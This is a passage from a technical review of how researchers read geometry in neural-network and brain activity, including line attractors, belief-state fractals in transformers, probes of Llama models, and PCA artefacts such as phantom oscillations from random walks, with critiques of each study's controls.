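which measures how fast the activity moves. A minimum of zero is a fixed point. A small minimum above zero is a slow point, where activity lingers. Near either kind of point, a matrix J approximates the rule, so that a small displacement δ becomes Jδ after one step. Displacements shrink along directions where J's eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grow where it is larger. One of their networks had to remember the latest setting of three on-off switches. It had a stable fixed point for each of the eight combinations, and unstable points in between guided the activity from one combination to another.

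To keep a running total, a network needs many resting states arranged in a line, called a line attractor. The eigenvalue along the line is 1 and all the others are smaller, so activity returns to the line after a disturbance and stays wherever it lands. Evidence moves the activity along the line, and the activity stays in place when the evidence pauses.

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues used this idea to explain how monkeys ignore irrelevant evidence. The monkeys watched moving coloured dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. Signals about both reached the prefrontal cortex, although only one mattered on each trial. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task and found that irrelevant evidence also affected its activity. This evidence pushed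 the activity off a line attractor but had little effect on where the activity returned to it.

To see how this can happen, let x be the position on the line and y the distance from it, and suppose a pulse of colour evidence adds 1 to y.

| | Rule for one step | Path after a colour pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matters | x becomes x + 0.5y, y becomes 0.5y | (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25), … towards (1, 0) |
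| Colour doesn't matter | x stays the same, y becomes 0.5y | (0, 1), (0, 0.5), (0, 0.25), … towards (0, 0) |

The line and the pulse are the same under both rules. The final position is x + y under the first rule and x under the second, so the weights that determine it change from (1, 1) to (1, 0). These weights are called the selection vector. A probe for colour would succeed under both rules just after the pulse. We can tell whether the network adds the colour to its total only by following the later path.

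The researchers could check this explanation against the rule F in the artificial network, but they had no such rule for the brain. They had also recorded most of the neurons separately and averaged over trials of the same kind, so their neural paths weren't single runs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later found that the recordings were fitted equally well by a model in which the recurrent rule changes with the context and one in which the context slightly changes the inputs before they arrive. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity accumulates along a line only early in the decision and then rotates, which a single line attractor doesn't explain.

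### Belief states in a small transformer

Transformers aren't recurrent, so they have no fixed points of this kind. But if researchers know exactly how the text was generated, they can calculate where the activity should be after each token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several states that an observer can't see, and at each step it emits a token and may change state.

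Their main example has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. An observer who sees only the tokens can't be sure of the state but can keep a probability for each one. If η is the row of these probabilities, the best update after token x is

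η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j and emits x. The denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees an A. The three states emit A with probabilities 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, which already add up to 1, so these are the new beliefs. Next comes a B:

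1. The process may have changed state. The probability of state 1 is now 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.7725, and the other two have 0.11375 each.
2. Multiplying by the probabilities of a B in each state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009.
3. Dividing by their sum gives 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
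| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last three rows all come after two tokens, so a signal for elapsed time would be the same in each. The beliefs differ, and they depend on the order of the tokens as well as the number of each. Tokens also move the belief by different amounts. After an A, a B moves it almost five times as far as another A does.

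Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller region inside it. Repeating these maps produces smaller and smaller copies of the same pattern, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The fractal is a much more detailed prediction than a line or a ring.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map b ≈ Wa + c from its 64-dimensional residual stream a to the correct belief b. The network reads at most ten tokens, so they could use every possible sequence. At the final layer, the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

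A linear map might produce an intricate picture by chance, so they ran several checks. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone can't explain it. It also appeared in held-out data when they fitted the map to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, keeping the same set of target points, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle. The shuffle is the most convincing check. The held-out test is weaker than it seems, because many of the held-out sequences differ from one used to fit the map only in an early token that hardly affects the belief.

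In this process, however, good predictions already require the belief. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same relation holds for the other tokens. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore contain the belief in some form, so the experiment can't separate the belief from the predictions.

A second process can distinguish belief states from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. For an observer who knows where a group starts, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the observer must remember it to predict the third. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the correct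 beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions.

This result required joining the activations from all the layers, because no single layer was enough. Four layers of 64 coordinates give a linear map a lot of freedom to arrange 36 clusters, so it would be a mistake to read too much into the exact arrangement. But the network clearly distinguishes between states that lead to the same next prediction.

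Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these beliefs or updates them by Bayes' rule. A linear arrangement isn't necessary for the task, since a hand-built transformer predicts the second process perfectly without one.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how a transformer could arrive at the beliefs. The exact update processes tokens one at a time, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions. The best approximation under that restriction starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token, computed as if that token were the only evidence. Corrections for older tokens are smaller, because the state may have changed since.

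For the sequence A, B in the process above, this sum gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14. These add up to 1 but can't be probabilities, because one is negative. The exact probabilities are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052, so the MLP has to correct the result. In trained one-layer transformers, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal after attention, which their formula had predicted, and the fractal of correct beliefs after the MLP. The formula also predicted the attention weights, which fell off exponentially with distance and hardly depended on the tokens. This is better evidence of belief updating than a linear map alone, because it connects the fractals to the computation that produces them.

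### A change of distribution in the middle of a run

Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, so work on full-size language models needs a simpler variable. Sarfati and colleagues, whose classifiers for the mean of a list of numbers were described earlier, also tested what happens when the mean changes. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then raised the mean to 700 without changing the standard deviation.

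The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. The activity followed a matching path, leaving the region for a mean of 300, passing through states that correspond to high uncertainty, and settling in the region for 700.

Whether it moved by the right amount depends on what one thinks the model should assume. An observer who believed that all the numbers came from a single normal distribution would average them. Three hundred numbers after the switch, its predicted mean would be

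(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

and its predicted standard deviation would be about 196. The model adapted much faster than this. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that it doesn't behave like an ideal observer under standard assumptions. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also discard old numbers, and would be a better standard for this test.

In a longer run, the input alternated between the two distributions every thousand numbers. The activity alternated too, which a signal for token position would not do. After later switches, the activity moved between the two regions faster and more directly. Its path therefore depended on the history of the run as well as on the old and new means, and a curve showing only the average activity for each mean would have hidden this.

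Sarfati and colleagues also altered the activity vectors for a mean of 300 to try to make the model predict numbers around 500. Moving in a straight line, by adding half the difference between the average vectors for 300 and 700, shifted the predicted mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following a smooth curve through the average vectors for the intermediate means kept the standard deviation much closer to 100. They also tried steering with classifier weights. A fixed direction again widened the predictions, while directions that changed along the range kept the spread steady, but only between 300 and 500.

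These interventions show that the directions affect the predictions and that a straight path changes two variables at once. They don't show that the model follows the curve when it updates its own beliefs. After a real switch, the model also passed through states with a wide spread.

Sarfati and colleagues traced one curve for the mean at a fixed spread, and another for the spread at a fixed mean. Adding the two curves didn't reproduce the surface formed by all combinations of mean and spread, so the two variables don't have separate effects on the activity. The additive model behind the Manifold Probe therefore fails even for this simple pair of variables.

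### Emotions over the course of a story

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to ordinary prose in *Stories in Space*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped in a cave, and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when he fell, and the sadness rating rose when he found the creatures. Both changes reversed after the rescue.

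In separate runs without any questions, they recorded the model's activity at the last token of each sentence. Linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings on new stories with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activity therefore contains information about the ratings before anyone asks for them. Because the ratings are the model's own later answers, the probes test whether its activity matches its behaviour, not whether it understood the story.

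Bigelow and colleagues then made two-dimensional maps of the ratings and of the activity, and measured the distances between the centres of the six emotions. The distances in the two maps correlated at 0.92. The distances between ratings also correlated at 0.93 with those from human judgements of how pleasant and how energetic each emotion is. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because six emotions have only 15 distances between them. For six arbitrary concepts, included for comparison, the correlation between ratings and activity was still 0.71. The researchers suggest that these concepts weren't fully unrelated, since stories about animals often involve magic.

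The evidence that activity follows the emotion from sentence to sentence is weaker still. Some of the stories are tragic and others lighthearted, so a probe could do well by detecting the overall tone, like the probe that used only the average of each run. The activity also encodes sentence number, so a probe could partly rely on position if sad moments tend to come in the middle and happy ones at the end. Comparing changes in the ratings with changes in the probe's predictions, at the same sentence number in different stories, would address both problems.

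Steering by adding the difference between average activity for high and low levels of an emotion changed the ratings, even at a single layer. Adding a probe's weights worked only at several layers in a row, because later layers cancelled the effect of adding them at one. Steering towards sadness also raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness. The size of these side effects had a correlation of 0.65 with the distances between emotions on the map of ratings. Ratings of sadness and anger tend to rise together in ordinary stories, so the side effects may reflect directions that mix the two emotions.

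### From layer to layer

Some researchers instead follow one token up through the layers and treat the layer number as a kind of time.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's vector before every attention and MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave 64 points per text. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and counted how many full turns the path made. The paths averaged 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers.

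The shuffle is too weak a control. In such a plot, a point moves right when the rate of change is positive and left when it is negative, so almost any fluctuating series, even a random walk, circles in the same direction. Shuffling presumably removes the circling because it breaks the link between each value and its rate of change.

They also replaced the vector at one layer with a point from a two-dimensional grid of principal components. After replacements in the middle layers, the path tended to return towards its normal course, but after replacements at the first layer or near the last, it often ended up far away. They interpret the return as self-correction. But the replacement erased everything outside two dimensions, so a return within those two is weak evidence that the network recovered the content of the text.

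In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), the same researchers calculated how a small change in the vector before each layer affects the vector after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a change at the first layer affected the last along only about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the number was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training causes much of this narrowing. They also found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the layers' matrices come in complex pairs, which they interpret as rotation. That figure is less informative, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix with 4,096 rows would also come in complex pairs.

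Neither study follows a task variable. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) at least had a label for whether the candidate answer to a question in each run was correct. They first tried simple measures of the path through the layers, such as the length of each step, the change in step length, and the angle between successive steps. Step length did best, but no measure worked consistently across datasets and models.

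They then trained a small recurrent network to classify answers from the full series of steps, over all layers and tokens. Trained on one set of science questions, it was right 79.3% of the time on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe at the middle layer. The linear probe is a weak comparison because the recurrent network has millions of weights. A nonlinear classifier that was given the same steps without their order is a better one, and it reached 73.2%, so order seems to help.

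Damirchi and colleagues argue that using the steps between successive vectors, instead of the vectors, removes information about particular words and keeps information about the reasoning process. But the steps add up to the final vector minus the first, so much of the information about words is still available. In their tests, the same classifier did better with the raw vectors than with the steps when trained on those science questions (83.6%), but worse when trained on another set (69.9%, compared with 76.8% for the steps). Correctness is a single label for the whole run, so even a perfect classifier would not show activity changing as a variable changes.

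Layer number is a poor substitute for task time. Each layer has its own weights, so a fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found that the match between the main directions one layer writes to and those the next layer reads from was about what chance would predict. A step between layers 3 and 4 is therefore hard to compare with a step between layers 23 and 24. Every run also passes through the same layers in the same order, so researchers can't separate depth from progress by adding a pause or reversing the evidence, as they can with tokens.

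The true value of the variable usually doesn't change between layers. A song's release year, for example, is the same at layer 5 as at layer 25. If the activity moves between those layers, the network may be working out the year, changing how it encodes it, or passing it on to other tokens. Researchers have no changing value to check the activity's path against.

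## Curves that appear when nothing is tracked

A path through activation space can look orderly even if every step along it is random. Suppose each layer of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream that is unrelated to the vectors the other layers add. PCA will still show a smooth arc, with a first component that changes steadily from the first layer to the last and a second that turns around in the middle. Here the first component does not represent progress through the computation, nor does the second represent something that happens halfway.

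### A random walk in many dimensions

A random walk starts at zero and adds an independent random step at each moment, x(t) = x(t−1) + ξ(t). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA shows when the walk has n steps and the space has far more than n dimensions. The argument goes roughly like this:

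1. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. If each step has length 1, the inner product of x(s) and x(t) is about the number of steps the two positions share, which is the smaller of s and t.
2. PCA amounts to finding the eigenvectors of this table of inner products, after subtracting the average position. Each eigenvector gives one component's value at every moment.
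3. The inverse of the table is simpler. Away from the ends, it turns a series f into 2f(t) − f(t−1) − f(t+1). (Laplacian eigenmaps uses the same matrix for points linked in a chain.)
4. This operation changes the size of a cosine but not its shape. For f(t) = cos(πkt/n), the result is 2(1 − cos(πk/n)) times f(t). The cosines that fit a walk with two free ends complete k = 1, 2, 3, … half-cycles between the start and the end.
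5. The variance of component k is proportional to the reciprocal of that factor, which in a long walk is close to n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component k has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The first three shares are about 61%, 15% and 7%, and twelve components account for 95%. By the 80% rule described earlier, the walk has an extrinsic dimension of three, although it uses a thousand independent directions, a new one at each step.

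Component k follows cos(πkt/n), with a height proportional to 1/k:

| | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third component | 0.33 | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Plotting any two of these components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by a point whose coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. With the first component as x and the second as y, the curve is y = x² − 0.5, the same parabola used earlier as an example of how a network might encode a variable.

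Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched the predicted curves closely. The steps can follow any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

If the walk has to return to its starting point, the waves complete full cycles and come in pairs, a cosine and a sine. The two waves in the first pair each account for about 30% of the variance, and plotting these first two components against each other gives a circle.

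Other kinds of walk also produce waves. If the steps have a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave as before. Momentum makes little difference in a long walk. If something keeps pulling the walk back towards a fixed point, the components are still waves, but the variance spreads over many of them, so a plot of the first two shows less of it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of two image classifiers, including the large network ResNet-50, during training and found that the variance was distributed over the components much as in a random walk with drift.

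### Telling the time from a random walk

The first component of a random walk predicts elapsed time almost perfectly. Let time s run from 0 to 1, so that the component is cos(πs). The covariance of the two is −2/π², and their variances are 1/12 and 1/2. The R² of a straight-line fit is therefore

R² = (2/π²)² / (1/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986

Adding the third component raises it to 0.998. Yet each step of the walk is drawn without regard to when it happens.

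Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, report an R² of 0.985 for a linear probe that reads the number of characters in the current line from the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also averaged the activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages. Six principal components of a random walk capture 91% of its variance, so these percentages alone would not distinguish character counting from a random walk. The case for counting rests on other evidence, including that the count restarts at each new line and that changing the activity changes where the model breaks the line.

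The probe for time fails on a second, independent walk. The first component's direction is a weighted sum of the first walk's steps. With n = 1,000 steps of length 1 in d = 10,000 dimensions, the first walk moves 2√(2n)/π, or about 28, along that direction. The second walk's steps are independent of that direction, so it typically moves only √(n/d), or about 0.3, along it. If both walks start at the same point, the probe's predicted time stays near the beginning throughout the second walk, and its R² is about −2, far worse than always guessing the average.

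Anyone who fits a probe to sequential data should therefore hold out whole runs for testing. Holding out random moments is not enough, because each one has close neighbours from the same run in the training set.

Success on new runs shows only that the runs follow a similar path. The random recurrent networks discussed earlier would pass this test, as would a random walk with a drift shared by all runs. The test is also hard to apply to curves of averages. If a researcher averages the activity for each of 31 dates, new sentences about the same dates will reproduce the same 31 points, even if a random walk generated them. Leaving out a few dates doesn't help much, because a random walk also puts the 14th between the 13th and the 15th.

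### Being misled in both directions

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob has described being misled by such a curve. He and a colleague were running a sampler, a program that explores the weights around a trained network by taking small, partly random steps. Every large-scale measurement indicated that the sampler was unbiased, but the top two principal components traced a strangely regular curve. They concluded that the sampler must still be drifting in some hidden directions. He later tried PCA on a pure random walk and saw similar pictures. A walk of 250 steps in 25 dimensions already showed the effect, so it doesn't require an enormous number of dimensions.

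He has also seen plots of activity across layers that people interpreted in the way described at the start of this section. A large language model's residual stream has far more dimensions than the model has layers, so the artefact can easily appear there.

A reply to his account warned against the opposite mistake of dismissing every such curve. If a process develops in stages, the first component from PCA tends to track how far the process has developed. The second component then tends to turn near the midpoint of the development, which may be far from the midpoint in time. This is a conjecture, for which the reply gives a partial proof.

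Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case where the turning point does seem meaningful. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule, drawn from a set of M fixed rules, from examples in the prompt. A network can solve this by memorising the M rules or by using ridge regression, a general method that also works for rules outside the set. The researchers described each network at each stage of training by its predictions on the same 512 prompts, then ran PCA on the paths of all the networks together. For intermediate values of M, the path first bent towards ridge regression and later turned towards memorisation.

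Because random walks bend too, they looked for independent evidence. They tested the networks on rules from outside the set, and the error fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at the same point in training as the turn in the second component. That point came after about 9,200 of the 150,000 training steps for M = 64 and about 34,400 for M = 512. They say they trust the turn only because of this agreement. Their caution seems right, because the artefact already explains why a path bends, so only the timing of the bend can serve as evidence. The curves also looked quite different when they spaced the checkpoints evenly instead of logarithmically.

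### Smooth signals

Shinn (2023) coined the term "phantom oscillations" for wave-like components in data that don't oscillate. Signals that are merely smooth in time or space can produce them, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*.

The general reason is short. Suppose the similarity between the activity for two values, s and t, depends only on the distance between them, so that it equals c(s − t). Multiplying the table of similarities by a wave gives

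Σₜ c(s − t) e^(iωt) = e^(iωs) × Σᵤ c(u) e^(−iωu)

The result is the same wave multiplied by the strength of that frequency in c, so the wave is an eigenvector. This holds exactly for values on a ring and approximately for values on a long line. If similarity fades gradually with distance, the low frequencies are strongest, so PCA lists the slowest waves first. Park (2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems on a grid whose statistics are the same everywhere, in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*.

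Suppose each of the twelve months has a vector of length 1. Neighbouring months, including December and January, have a similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. The first two principal components are then the cosine and sine of the month's position in the year. Each explains 19% of the variance, and plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle in calendar order. The next two components go through two cycles a year and explain 15% each. The circle appears even though months two or more places apart have no similarity. The only information about the year as a whole is that December resembles January, and without that link PCA would produce an open arch.

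Shifting a signal has the same effect as smoothing it. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made a list of 250 numbers by repeating each of 50 random levels five times. He made 1,000 copies, shifted each by a random amount, wrapping the end round to the start, and ran PCA on them. The components were sine waves, although the original list was jagged. All shifts were equally likely, so the similarity between two positions depended only on the distance between them.

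Dyer and Kording illustrate how little principal components reveal with three datasets whose components are exactly the same: an oval cloud of points, several separate clusters, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Isomap would show that the dinosaur is a single curve, which PCA can't do.

### Neurons that respond at slightly different times

Kobak and colleagues found derivative-like decision components in the vibration task, probably because they pooled neurons from many recording sessions and the timing of an animal's response varies between sessions.

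Suppose every neuron follows the same signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and responds early by a small amount τᵢ. To a first approximation,

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

The first term has the same shape in every neuron, scaled by aᵢ. The second term is the signal's rate of change, scaled by aᵢτᵢ. Since the two sets of scaling factors differ, the activity varies along two directions instead of one, and PCA returns z and something close to z′ as separate components. Larger shifts bring in second and higher derivatives.

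The extra component isn't necessarily small. If z is a bell-shaped pulse with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, all neurons respond equally strongly, and the shifts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, this second component has about an eighth of the variance of the first.

The two components form a loop when plotted against each other, starting at the origin and returning to it after one turn. While the pulse rises, z grows and z′ is positive. At the peak, z′ passes through zero, and it is negative as the pulse falls. A researcher might conclude that the population's activity rotates, even though the loop arose only because one pulse reached some neurons before others.

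### The dispute over rotation in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued about such loops for years. Churchland and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, reported that activity in the motor cortex rotates while a monkey reaches, even though reaching isn't a rhythmic movement. They saw this as a sign that the motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which the present state largely determines the next one.

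They used a method called jPCA, which fits the rule dx/dt = Mx to the activity and requires M to equal minus its transpose. A matrix like this can't stretch or shrink anything, so every motion it describes is a rotation. The method then picks out the planes with the strongest rotation. It will find such planes in almost any data that change over time, so the important measure is how well they fit.

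Lebedev and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, objected that loops also appear when neurons simply respond in a consistent sequence. Dyer and Kording cite this paper as showing that jPCA can find rotational dynamics where none exist.

The pulse example supports the objection to the loop itself, but the original claim was also that the present state determines the next. If so, one rule should describe many different reaches, and the state just before a reach should predict the path that follows. Subtracting the average over all reaches removes any sequence that is identical in each of them, but not one whose strength varies from reach to reach, so the subtraction weakens the objection without fully answering it. A fairer comparison would use surrogate data that are as smooth as the recordings and have similar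 timing, but contain no rule linking one state to the next.

Both sides recognize that a sequence of responses is a real property of the brain, not noise. They disagree about whether the activity at one moment produces the activity at the next or something outside the recorded population drives both.

### Ripples in language models

Curves in language models often twist through more dimensions than seem necessary to represent their variable. In the character-counting study, the average vectors for different line lengths lie on a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. Nearby lengths have similar vectors, lengths further apart have vectors that point in partly opposite directions, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal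 processing.

A random walk can't explain the ringing. The cosine similarity between its positions at s and a later t is √(s/t), which falls steadily as t increases. Subtracting the average position first makes the similarities between distant positions negative, but they never turn positive again. These similarities use the full vectors, so they don't depend on a choice of components. The higher frequencies are missing from the model's own representation, whereas the random walk still has them and only the plot leaves them out.

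There are two main explanations for the ripples. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces them to how often words appear together in text. For two months, this depends only on the time between them, so the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table are waves. Word embedding models, which give each word a fixed vector, learn vectors whose inner products reflect such a table. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are words, they keep only the strongest waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry in time produces the circle of months and the smooth curve of years in word embeddings. They also derive the exact shapes and find that these match the shapes in large language models.

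They also removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle persisted. They prove that it should persist if a hidden variable, such as the time of year, controls which words occur together. For example, words about snow are common near both December and January, so these months have similar vectors even if no sentence contains both.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries. On a ring, the first two waves give a circle, and adding cos 2θ as a third coordinate bends it into the edge of a saddle. This would explain the third dimension that Modell and colleagues found in the vectors for months. For stars and other objects in the sky, the relevant symmetry is rotation of a sphere, and the theory reproduces a spherical arrangement previously found in language models.

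If this account is right, a model could acquire a circle of months just by learning which words occur together, without doing any calendar computation. That would help explain why Tiblias and colleagues found a well-fitting circle of dates in a model that answered questions about dates little better than chance.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as a result of efficient packing. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use too much space, and putting them all along a single direction would require either very long vectors or very small differences between neighbours. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their vectors stay about the same length.

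They illustrate this with a ring of vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. Keeping only the five strongest components gives the best approximation in five dimensions, and it rings. The effect is easy to calculate if the five components (a constant, and the cosine and sine of θ and 2θ) all have equal weight. The similarity between two points separated by an angle Δ is then

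(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

The cosine similarity between two points on the ring starts at 1, reaches zero when they are 72° apart, falls to −0.25 at about 104°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the ring. Five dimensions aren't enough to make all the distant pairs perpendicular, so their similarity is negative at some distances and positive at others.

In a second illustration, 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attract their six nearest neighbours on each side and repel all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve without anyone calculating components. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions produces more ripples. In three dimensions, the points form a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours and dates.

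The two explanations share most of their mathematics. Both start with similarities that depend only on distance, then keep a limited number of waves. Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, but which curve is optimal depends on a pattern of similarity chosen in advance. The explanations differ on where that pattern comes from. In one, the model inherits it from the text, and in the other, it reflects how precisely the model must distinguish values.

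The symmetry account has the better evidence for months of the year, since it predicts the shapes from measurable statistics and has held up when sentences were removed. It is harder to apply to line length, because no word stands for "43 characters into the line" and so there is no simple co-occurrence table for the counts. The model has to add up the lengths of tokens. Packing is a more natural explanation for line length, but it also fits imperfectly, because the features for larger counts respond to wider ranges, so similarity doesn't depend on distance alone. Training small models on altered text could test both accounts. The symmetry account predicts that changing how often months occur together should change the strength of each wave, while the packing account predicts that requiring finer distinctions should add ripples.

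### Waves in an order that smoothness can't explain

The order of the waves helps show where they come from. When they come from smoothness, the slowest wave is first and each faster one has less variance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a different pattern in networks that learned modular addition, where sums wrap round like hours on a clock. In one network, the first two components of the vectors for the numbers had frequency 35, the next two had frequency 8, and the fifth had frequency 25. Plotting two components with the same frequency against each other gave a circle, and plotting two with different frequencies gave a Lissajous curve. These curves resemble those of a random walk, but smooth similarity between neighbouring numbers wouldn't put frequency 35 before 8. They come from frequencies in the vectors that the network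 learned.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, checked whether their results might be phantom oscillations. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds each one together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The networks learned a vector for each possible number, and these vectors formed a helix in their first three principal components.

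The researchers first kept only the leading components, set the others to zero, and ran the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components preserved most of the accuracy, and the researchers argue that meaningless components would have lost much more. But binding energy changes fairly smoothly with the number of protons, so we would expect a network that predicts it to rely on slow waves whether or not the helix has any significance of its own. The check shows that the network depends on these components, but it doesn't rule out smoothness as the reason for their shape.

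The second check is more convincing. One of the three leading components separated even numbers of protons from odd ones. A pattern that alternates at every step has the highest possible frequency, so it would rank last if the components only reflected smoothness. The pattern also has a physical explanation, since protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, and nuclei with even numbers of each are more tightly bound. Networks with a clearer separation made smaller errors on nuclei that weren't in their training data.

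The helix itself is less certain. Kitouni and colleagues fitted it to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix, so they could have seen what they hoped to see. In its favour, the helix appeared when they trained networks to predict binding energy and never when they trained them only on other properties, although many of those networks also put the numbers roughly in order. A general tendency of PCA to produce waves wouldn't explain this difference. Changing the helix's dimensions also changed the predictions systematically. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, and widening it made them fall more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei.

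## Confounds in the task, the data and the decoder

A curve plotted against one variable may reflect the network's encoding of another variable correlated with it. In line-wrapped text, for example, the number of characters in the current line rises with the number of tokens in it. Suppose every line has 17 tokens, and tokens have 4.5 characters on average, including spaces, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the lengths of different tokens are unrelated, the character count at the k-th token has a mean of 4.5k and a variance of 6.25k. Across the line, the means have a variance of 4.5² × (17² − 1)/12 = 486, and the variation around them adds another 56 on average. A probe for the character count could therefore reach an R² of 486/542, or 0.90, on a network that encodes only each token's position in the line.

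### Holding position fixed

When two variables are correlated, holding one fixed while the other varies can show which one a probe follows. If ten tokens take up 30 characters in one line and 70 in another, a probe that follows the character count should give readings that differ by about 40.

Ordinary text can provide the same test if the researcher compares only tokens in the same place. Among tenth tokens, the count still has a standard deviation of 7.9 characters, and the token's place can't predict any of that variation. R² will usually fall even if the network tracks the count, because there is less variation to explain. A probe with a typical error of 5 characters has an R² of 0.95 over the whole line but only 0.60 among tenth tokens, so it is better to compare the errors in characters.

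*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind on activity from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. The probes had to distinguish states that recover the answer to a question from states that fail to. Success rates differ between positions in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. They scored all probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

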